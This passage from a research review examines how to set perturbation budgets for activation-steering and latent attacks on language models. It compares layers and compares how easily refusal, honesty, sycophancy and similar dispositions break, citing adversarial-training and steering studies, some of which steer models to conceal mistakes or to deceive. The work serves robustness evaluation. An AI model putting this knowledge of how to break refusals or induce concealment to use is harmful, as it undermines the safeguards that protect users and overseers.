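| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa v3 large, a text classifier | Fixed share of the activation norm | Accuracy after adversarial training | 3 of 24 |
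| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | L2 radius | Harmful compliance after adversarial training | 8 to 16 of 36 |
| Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | Math accuracy with a trained vector added | 14 to 16 of 28 |

Casper and colleagues' sweep is the most useful for judging relative strength, because they held the bound at the same fraction of the norm at every layer. The benefit still varied by layer. Most early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best on average over three training runs. Norm growth can't explain that difference, since the bound grew with the norm. They also used an early layer, the fourth of 32, when they trained Llama 2 7B.

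Merzouk and colleagues found in their sweep that attacks limited to the embedding or the final layers were markedly less effective than attacks on the middle layers. They suggest that the model represents personality at intermediate depth, after processing the surface wording but before computing an output. The budget's unit may also contribute to the difference. If the radius was the same at every layer, it was a smaller fraction of the activation norm at the late layers. At the embedding, where activations often have small norms, the radius could have exceeded the norm and produced a state of little use for training.

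Both of these sweeps measure which layers are most useful to attack during training, judged by the model's later responses to text. They don't measure at which layer the smallest push makes the model fail. The two layers can differ, because a layer might be very easy to attack if a small push there produces a state that no prompt could cause, and training against such states may do little for the model's resistance to prompts.

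Sinii and colleagues froze the model, used reinforcement learning on math problems to train one vector added at a single layer, and repeated this for each layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 14.3 percent to 35.1 with the vector at layer 0, 40.1 at layer 16 and 29.4 at the last layer. With vectors at all layers together, it reached 42.9. The vectors could grow to any length, so the results don't show how small a vector would have been enough for these gains.

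The last-layer vector worked largely by making the model begin its output with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without the vector produced about three quarters of the gain. This fits the expectation that a perturbation at a late layer can make certain tokens more likely but has little remaining computation to affect.

The trained vectors scored only about 21 percent at layers 23 and 24, compared with 35.5 percent at layer 22 and 38.2 percent at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to the normalization at the input of layer 25. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 0 to 21 all scored between 21.0 and 24.7 percent. The choice of layer can therefore affect results much more in one model than in another.

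The Latent Vulnerability Score of Jiang and colleagues comes closer to measuring ease of attack, apart from its misleading peaks at the embedding. But they planted a weakness at a middle layer of the modified models, so we can't use those models' scores to tell where a model is weakest after ordinary training.

### Dividing a budget among several layers

Perturbations can add up across layers even when each layer has its own limit. An attacker allowed a relative strength of 0.06 at every layer can turn the activation by 3.4 degrees at each one. If the layers in between don't counteract these turns, 27 of them add up to more than 90 degrees.

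How much pushes at different layers reinforce each other depends on how later layers change their directions. Sinii and colleagues found that a trained vector's effect drifted as it passed through later layers and soon had little in common with the vectors trained there. But the effects converged again before the output, and in Qwen the average effects of vectors at any two layers except the last had a cosine of at least 0.75 by then. If four such effects have equal length at that point, their sum is at least 3.6 times as long as one of them, close to the maximum of four. All these vectors were trained for the same task, and the parts of a joint attack would also share a task.

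When Merzouk and colleagues attacked the embedding and four layers together, they needed fewer training steps to reach a given level of robustness than when they attacked any single layer. If the radius of 6 applied to each place separately, the total perturbation in the joint attack could also be up to five times as large, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from attacking more layers and how much from the larger budget.

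A researcher can instead fix a total perturbation length and divide it among the layers. In the following invented example, the total is 24, and the activation norms at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 are 50, 75, 110 and 200. A perturbation in the most sensitive direction at each of these layers is amplified by the later layers by a factor of 2, 4, 3 and 1, respectively. The last column gives an upper limit on the combined change at the end of the model.

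| Rule | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 30 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| In proportion to the norm | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 51 |
| Equal effect at the output | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 46 |
| Attacker's choice | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

If perturbations have the same length at every layer, their strength relative to the activation norm falls from 0.12 at layer 8 to 0.03 at layer 30. Scaling them to the norm makes the relative strength 0.055 at every layer, but the perturbation at layer 16 can still change the output three times as much as the one at layer 8. Adjusting for each layer's sensitivity removes this difference, but it requires estimating Jacobians, which depend on the prompt and are accurate only for small perturbations.

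If the attacker can divide the total budget freely among layers, the best choice under this linear approximation is to use all of it at the most sensitive layer. A worst-case test should allow this freedom, because any fixed division might limit the attack on the model's weakest layer. The total should then be measured relative to each layer's typical activation norm. Otherwise, the attacker will favor layers with small activations merely because a perturbation of a given length has more effect there.

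### Choosing where to attack

The easiest way to choose a layer is to fix a fraction of the depth in advance, as Aparin and Gaintseva did when they steered at three quarters. This prevents researchers from picking a favorable layer afterward, so it suits tracking one model through several training stages, but it is less suitable for comparing models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three quarters of the depth is layer 21, just before the layers where Sinii and colleagues' vectors failed, and a slightly larger fraction would have selected one of those layers.

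*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used the model's activations to choose where to steer. It steered at layer 40, in the middle of a range of layers where a classifier could most accurately predict the behavior, which left half the network to act on the change. But a classifier's accuracy shows only where the activations contain information about the behavior, and steering may change the behavior most at a different layer.

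A researcher can search over many layers and strengths and keep the best combination. For each of seven behaviors, Raj picks the coefficient with the largest effect on the behavior among those that satisfy a constraint. If the researcher searches on one set of prompts and reports results on another, the search gives a fair estimate of what steering can achieve. It doesn't support a claim that a model is safe, because testing only the layer that is best on average may miss prompts on which the model fails only when steered at other layers.

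Testing a claim such as "no push of relative strength 0.06 at any single layer makes this model comply" means attacking every layer and counting a prompt as a failure if any attack succeeds. If attacks at three layers each break a different 20 percent of prompts, the worst-case failure rate is 60 percent. The random control needs the same number of attempts, because a control that succeeds independently on 2 percent of prompts at each of 32 layers will succeed at least once on 48 percent of prompts.

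Testing every layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 times as much compute as testing one. Skipping layers reduces the compute, but the sharp dip in Qwen shows that neighboring layers can behave very differently. If a developer trained the model against attacks at particular layers, the layers in between are especially important to test, because the defense may not cover them. Testing a claim about pushes at several layers at once requires a separate joint attack.

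A budget needs to mean the same at different layers when a researcher wants to say that a model is weaker at layer 12 than at layer 24, or to compare one study's result at layer 12 with another's at layer 24. For a worst-case claim, it is enough to state the limit at each layer and report whether the attack found a failure within it.

### A test of the common unit

Researchers could test whether relative strength means the same at different layers by running one optimized attack at every layer of several models, with the same prompts, token positions and number of search steps. For each prompt and layer, they would record the smallest relative strength that causes a failure. If the unit does mean the same, the curves of failure rate against relative strength should nearly coincide across layers within each model.

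The results so far suggest that one budget does not mean the same at different layers. It would then be more useful to know whether the differences follow a stable pattern. If layer 24 always needed about twice the relative strength of layer 12, across prompts and in other versions of the model, a conversion factor would make the two comparable. Researchers could also divide each strength at which the model fails by the amplification that the Jacobian predicts, then check whether the layers' curves move closer together on models they had not used to develop the correction. If neither correction works, results from different layers have no common scale, and studies would have to report each layer separately.

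## Whether dispositions can be compared under one budget

Suppose that pushes at layer 12 of a model break its refusals at a relative strength of 0.05 but its honesty only at 0.10. Both pushes act on the same activations, so raw length and relative strength give the same ranking. We can conclude that refusal is the weaker disposition only if the two tests match in the size of the pushes, the quality of the direction or search behind them, and the amount of change that counts as a failure.

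Perturbation sizes can differ unnoticed when the unit depends on the disposition. If a coefficient of 1 means adding the steering vector once, and the honesty vector is twice as long as the refusal vector, then at equal coefficients the honesty perturbation is twice as large.

A vector that is poorly aligned with the most damaging direction needs a stronger push to have the same effect. Suppose refusal and honesty would each fail under a push of 0.05 in their own most damaging direction, and only the part of a push along that direction has any effect. A refusal vector with a cosine of 0.8 to that direction then needs a strength of 0.0625, while an honesty vector with a cosine of 0.4 needs 0.125. Honesty therefore looks twice as robust as refusal, although the two are equally robust.

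Failure is also harder to define for some dispositions than for others. A model that writes working instructions for a weapon has clearly failed to refuse, but it can be unclear whether leaving out an embarrassing fact is dishonest.

### Seven behaviors under a limit on lost accuracy

Raj comes closest to a direct comparison, covering seven behaviors in each of four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). The behaviors are sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (favoring the model's own continued operation), myopic reward (favoring immediate reward) and coordination with other AI systems. Hallucination is the closest of these to honesty, which Raj does not include.

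Every test question has two answers, one of which shows the behavior. If the model gives them the logits z₊ and z₋, the score for that question is

e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

which is the probability of the answer that shows the behavior when only those two are possible. The *gain* from steering is the change in the average score, in the intended direction. Raj chooses each operating point in three steps:

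1. **Layer.** Steer at every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most. Try nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around it, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. Capability plays no part in this step.
2. **Permitted coefficients.** At that layer, measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). For each test k, let L_k(α) be the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A coefficient is allowed if the smallest L_k(α) is at least −λ, where the permitted loss λ is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
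3. **Strength.** Keep the allowed coefficient with the largest gain, then test it on new questions without further adjustment.

The best layer varied by behavior. In Llama 3.1, it was layer 12 for myopic reward, 13 for refusal and 16 for sycophancy, so equal coefficients would not give equal relative strengths. Raj therefore also reports the relative strength of each setting.

There were 56 cases for each permitted loss, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviors and two directions. In some cases no push was both useful and allowed, so Raj left the model unsteered. A nonzero push passed on new data if its gain was still reliably above zero and all three tests still met the limit.

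| Permitted loss | Cases with a nonzero push | Survived on new data | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survivors make up 16, 71 and 77 percent of all 56 cases. The behavioral effects carried over well to new questions, with an average gain of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 pushes kept their effect, so nearly all the failures came from lost accuracy.

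Some of those failures may be statistical. Suppose steering changes 5 percent of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points, so steering breaks the 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate there may partly reflect wide intervals. In a comparison of dispositions, a tight limit therefore penalizes a vector that changes many answers, even if it does no net harm.

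### What the accuracy limit makes comparable

A shared limit lets us compare how far each behavior moves for the same permitted loss on the same three tests. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy without making the model less useful needs that information. The comparison is much less informative about which disposition is weaker.

The selected pushes need not reach the limit. If the gain for one behavior peaks at a coefficient of 1, Raj stops there even if 2 is allowed. The pushes selected for two behaviors under the same 3-point limit may therefore cause losses of 0.5 and 2.9 points. The procedure also selects the push with the largest effect within the limit, whereas a robustness test finds the smallest push that causes a failure.

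The limit also restricts some dispositions more than others. Hallucination and MMLU both involve factual knowledge, so a push that makes a model accept false statements may directly lower its MMLU score. A push toward seeking immediate reward has no such obvious link to the protected tests. Hallucination could therefore look more robust under the same limit because the tests partly measure what is being attacked. KL budgets measured on the prompts under test have the same circularity.

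Gains are not comparable between behaviors with different starting probabilities. If a model already chooses the refusing answer with an average probability of 0.95, steering can add at most 0.05. A behavior that starts at 0.5 can gain ten times as much.

### How good the directions were

Raj compared the 109 distinct nonzero settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind per setting. The first kind were random directions of the same length as the steering vector. The second came from the same contrasting examples with the labels shuffled. The third were random directions scaled to match the steering vector's KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviors. The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124. The last column gives the share of settings in which the steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

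| Control | Average gain | Steering vector above the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Same KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages make the controls look weaker than they are, because random directions push the score up about as often as down and the effects cancel. The last column is more informative, although with 20 directions the 97.5th percentile falls between the two largest values. Raj treats it as descriptive only. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where the steering vector beat them in only 17 of 32 settings. Some shuffled vectors may be partial copies of the original, as Luo and colleagues found with their sign-flipped controls.

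These controls show that most of the vectors are much better than chance. To compare dispositions, we would also need to know how close each vector comes to the best direction for its behavior, which a random control can't measure.

Sampling noise is probably a small part of the problem. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) rebuilt a vector for hiding instructions from random subsets of its contrasting pairs. With five pairs, the median cosine to the full vector was 0.79 in MiniMax-M2.5 and 0.94 in Qwen3 14B. With 40 pairs, it was 0.98 and 0.99. Raj's smallest set has 204 pairs, so more examples would probably not change the vectors much. But a stable vector can still be poor, because all the subsets share any bias in the method.

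The choice of method makes a larger difference. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models, most of them by steering. Trained interventions tended to have stronger effects than directions computed straight from activations, at the same level of side effects. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The study steered toward topics and other concepts, not dispositions, but its results suggest that an ordinary steering vector may have much less effect than the best available intervention.

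Two reasonable interventions can give very different results even for a single disposition. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured how much of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior two interventions closed. A vector applied to the prompt at layer 15 closed 54.5 percent of the gap, another applied to the reply at layer 20 closed 21.0 percent, and the two together closed 74.9 percent. If a researcher had tested sycophancy with the second vector and refusal with one like the first, sycophancy would have looked much more robust than refusal.

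### The same relative strength for every behavior

In a separate experiment, Raj fixed the relative strength at 0.20 for all seven behaviors, steered toward each one in turn, and measured the other six. Repeating this at seven depths in all four models gave 1,176 measurements.

The direction of a side effect was somewhat predictable from the cosine between two steering vectors. When the vectors pointed in similar directions, pushing along one tended to raise the other behavior too, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine and effect. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs, so cosine did not predict the size of the effect. Side effects were largest at 42 percent of the model's depth, where they averaged about 0.036 in probability, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths.

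The experiment matches the size of the push, but Raj reports only the pairs in which the two behaviors differ. Measuring each vector's effect on its own behavior at a strength of 0.20 would have compared the seven more directly, but it would have taken another 196 measurements. Even then, the result would compare seven particular vectors, and a small effect could mean either that the disposition is robust or that the vector is poor.

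### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj also checked the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tests that the limit did not cover. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K figure is rough because each case used only 64 questions. The fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

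Perplexity tended to increase more for behaviors pushed at a higher relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82. All these settings had met the same accuracy limit when Raj selected them, so the limit did not equalize the general disturbance to the model.

The multiple-choice effects carried over to free-form answers for only one of three behaviors. Raj gave each model 24 prompts per behavior, and a language model that was not shown the condition scored the replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behavior.

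| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering against sycophancy lowered its score by 0.94, while steering against refusal lowered its score by 0.37. A point on the sycophancy scale need not represent the same amount of change as a point on the refusal scale, and Raj did not check the scores against human ratings, so refusal may not be two and a half times as robust as the ratio of these drops suggests. The hallucination score rose under both directions, which looks more like general damage than control of the behavior.

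Raj's treatment of broken replies also affects how strong refusal appears. Steering Llama 3.1 against refusal produced text that never ended on 7 of the 24 prompts, and Raj excluded those prompts from the scores. A tester could reasonably count endless text as a failure to refuse, as a failure of the attack, or as missing data.

One example that Raj chose for its contrast is just as ambiguous. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, the steered Llama 3.1 said it couldn't provide information on that, but then gave general tips such as maximizing deductions. Whether a grader would call this a refusal or compliance depends on whether they read only the opening or the whole response. The advice is also harmless, so a grader looking for dangerous content would find no failure.

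### Strengths used for honesty

Herbster and colleagues steered honesty and compassion with the same procedure in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. For honesty, a system prompt told the model to conceal a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asked about it. For compassion, the system prompt made the model dismissive toward users in distress. The steering vector had to restore honesty or compassion while the system prompt stayed in place.

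Their unit is the *class separation*, the distance along the steering direction between the average good reply and the average bad one. The table gives the best settings for adding a fixed vector. Another language model scored the traits from 0 to 100.

| Model and trait | Coefficient | Bad prompt, no steering | Steering all tokens | Steering the reply only | Good prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
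| Llama, honesty | 4 | 24 | 75 | 38 | 93 |
| Llama, compassion | 2 | 25 | 78 | 62 | 81 |
| Qwen, honesty | 5 | 31 | 80 | 45 | 94 |
| Qwen, compassion | 3 | 20 | 71 | 60 | 83 |

Honesty needed a larger coefficient than compassion in both models, but the choice of unit may be why it appears harder to shift, at least in Qwen. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception in a multi-agent game, reuses the Qwen honesty vector and reports a class separation of 5.38 activation units. The standard deviation of honest replies along the same direction is 0.55. A coefficient of 5 therefore moves activations by about 27 units, or 49 standard deviations. For compassion, Herbster and colleagues report displacements of up to about 100 standard deviations at their highest coefficient, 5. If displacement grows in proportion to the coefficient, the coefficient of 3 used for compassion gives about 60. Honesty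 would then need the larger push in class separations but the smaller one in standard deviations.

Coefficients can be just as misleading within one trait. Besides adding a fixed vector, Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that change only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves such a token to a set point among the honest replies or beyond them, and the other reflects it across the boundary. For honesty in Qwen, the chosen coefficients were 5 for the fixed vector, 36 for the set point and 4 for the reflection. These move a token at the average dishonest position by distances of 27, 25 and 22, so the longest push is less than a quarter longer than the shortest even though the largest coefficient is nine times the smallest.

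Steering only the reply, rather than all tokens, weakened the effect on honesty much more than the effect on compassion. In Llama, steering all tokens closed 74 percent of the gap in honesty and 95 percent of the gap in compassion, while steering only the reply closed 20 percent and 66 percent. The pattern was much the same in Qwen. The push to each token was the same size in both conditions, so a comparison of dispositions has to match which tokens are steered as well as the size of the push. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to answer.

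The honesty direction is also less certain. Herbster and colleagues obtained their directions from a classifier and compared them with the difference between average activations. For compassion, the average cosine between the two was at least 0.98 in both models, but for honesty in Qwen it was only 0.80. If one of these honesty directions is right, a push along the other has to be 25 percent longer to move the activation equally far along the right one.

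Herbster and colleagues limited steering strength by coherence, so the losses in other abilities were uneven. In Llama, the fixed vector lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. Neither setting would have passed even Raj's 5-point limit. Part of the loss from honesty steering occurred because neutral tokens fell near the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side. The set-point method therefore pushed them as well, and accuracy fell by about 16 points. That loss does not indicate how strong the model's disposition to honesty is.

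The honesty direction was effective beyond the prompts that produced it. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the fixed vector raised Llama's honesty from 53.6 to 77.1 percent. Applying the set-point method to the deceivers in a social deduction game raised their opponents' win rate from 49 to 95 percent.

All these strengths are for restoring honesty in a model under pressure to lie. They can't be compared with the strength that breaks refusal, because overcoming a malicious instruction may take a much larger or smaller push than making an honest model lie. Steering can have unequal effects in opposite directions. In Raj's free-form results, steering against refusal lowered it, but steering toward refusal did not raise it.

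### Refusal, hallucination and bias under one KL limit

In the *SteeringSafety* benchmark (formerly SteeringControl), Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied one limit to several targets. They used five steering methods to suppress refusal and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1 nats. To score effectiveness, they divided each improvement by the largest improvement possible.

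Refusal changed the most. The two best methods exceeded 50 percent effectiveness on refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while no method reached 20 percent on bias. Siu and colleagues warn against ranking the dispositions by these figures because the starting points and the room for improvement differ. They also pushed refusal toward harmful behavior but hallucination and bias toward better behavior, so the experiment compares weakening one disposition with strengthening others.

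The ranking also depends on the method. The table gives effectiveness divided by the average size of the side effects on other behaviors. ACE replaces each activation's component along the difference between two averages with a typical value. PCA adds the direction in which contrasting activations vary most.

| Model and method | Refusal | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ACE | 7.91 | 0.33 |
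| Llama 3.1 8B, PCA | 0.54 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ACE | 9.68 | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PCA | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Refusal seems far easier to shift than hallucination with ACE, but PCA reverses the order in both models. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that refusal has a sharp boundary, which suits methods based on averages, while hallucination is not a single axis. If they are right, testing all dispositions with the same method doesn't make the comparison fair, because the method can suit one disposition better than another.

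Steering one disposition can also change others, which further complicates the comparison. Suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Reducing hallucination shifted political views to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1. In one setting without the KL limit, steering against hallucination also led Llama 3.1 to answer some harmful requests. A tester looking for the smallest push that breaks refusal should therefore also check refusals during the attacks on honesty and sycophancy.

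### No shared optimized attack

A steering vector may not be a good direction for testing a disposition. An optimized attack could reduce that uncertainty by searching for the most damaging direction for each disposition. Searches of arXiv found no study that applies one optimized attack budget to several dispositions. Jiang and colleagues attack only refusal of harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues attack many personality traits under one radius during training, but their results don't show which trait gave way first.

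Comparing dispositions under one budget is harder than reusing the same ε. An attack on refusal can aim for the same short opening on every request, but lies have no common opening. An honesty attack might have to target a specific false sentence of 20 tokens, which is harder to force than a four-token opening that agrees to the request. Refusal could then fail at a smaller ε merely because its target is shorter or was already more likely before the attack. The comparison would need targets with similar lengths and similar starting probabilities.

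An attack may also cause a false answer by damaging the model's knowledge rather than by making it lie. A model with damaged knowledge would give the same wrong answer to a neutral question, so a tester can check for this by asking the neutral question under the same perturbation. Only a model that answers it correctly and then contradicts itself is dishonest in MASK's sense.

The prompts used to test each disposition also have to be equally demanding. Without steering, Llama 3.3 70B was honest on 53.6 percent of the MASK questions, so it failed 46.4 percent of them at a budget of zero. The models in *SteeringSafety* complied with fewer than 5 percent of plain harmful requests before steering. MASK pressures a model to lie, while a plain harmful request adds no pressure to comply, so a difference in failing budgets between these two sets would largely reflect the prompts.

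### Moving the failure threshold

The comparison depends heavily on how failure is defined. Suppose a researcher attacks refusal and honesty in one model with equally good searches and equally demanding prompts. Graders score the damage to each disposition from 0 (intact) to 100 (gone).

| Relative strength | Damage to refusal | Damage to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 30 |
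| 0.06 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.08 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 95 | 60 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 65 |

If a score of 25 counts as failure, honesty fails at a strength of 0.04 and refusal at 0.08, so refusal is more robust. If failure requires a score of 60, refusal still fails at 0.08 but honesty holds until 0.10, so honesty is more robust. The threshold hardly affects the strength at which refusal fails, because refusal collapses suddenly. Honesty declines gradually, so the strength at which it fails depends mainly on whether evasions and omissions count as failures or only outright lies do.

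The same choice arises with the grading scale used by Herbster and colleagues. Llama's steered honesty score of 75 falls at the top of the band for partial disclosure, while its compassion score of 78 falls in the band for strong compassion. On average, steering restored both traits if partial disclosure is enough to count as honesty, and only compassion otherwise.

Dispositions could share a threshold defined as a fraction of the gap between two reference behaviors, as in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. A disposition would fail when a push closes at least half the gap between the model's normal score and its score under a prompt that asks for the opposite behavior. This makes scores on different scales comparable, but the result depends on the prompt. Suppose a push lowers honesty from 93 to 55. That closes 55 percent of the gap if the malicious prompt brings honesty down to 24, which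 counts as a failure, but only 43 percent if a harsher prompt brings it down to 4, which does not.

Half the gap also may not be equally serious for every disposition. Half of a dangerous recipe may be useless, but a user who is told only half of the truth may be completely misled. A developer could instead set each threshold at the point where the behavior would cause a stated level of harm. This would answer a practical question about risk, but it would require a judgment about harm that can't be derived from measuring activations.

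### What would settle the question

A convincing comparison would run one optimized attack on several dispositions in the same models, with the same layers, token positions and number of search attempts. Researchers would match targets and prompt difficulty across dispositions, and have people set several failure thresholds for each disposition before seeing any results. They would then record the smallest perturbation strength that caused failure for every prompt at every threshold, both as relative strength and in at least one unit based on output change.

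Researchers would also need to check whether the searches had come equally close to the smallest perturbation that causes each disposition to fail. If ten times as many steps lower the failing strength for honesty from 0.10 to 0.05 but leave refusal at 0.05, the original gap came from stopping the honesty search too early. If refusal still fails at a lower strength after longer searches, at every reasonable threshold and in both units, it would be fair to call it the weaker disposition in those models.

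Until someone runs that experiment, changes within each disposition are easier to interpret than differences between dispositions. Suppose a training stage lowers the median failing strength from 0.08 to 0.04 for refusal and from 0.10 to 0.09 for honesty, with the attack and thresholds unchanged. Refusal has lost half its margin and honesty a tenth. A developer could reasonably investigate refusal first, even without knowing whether 0.04 for refusal is better or worse than 0.09 for honesty. Repeating the comparison at other thresholds would show whether the larger loss in refusal depends on how the developer defined failure.
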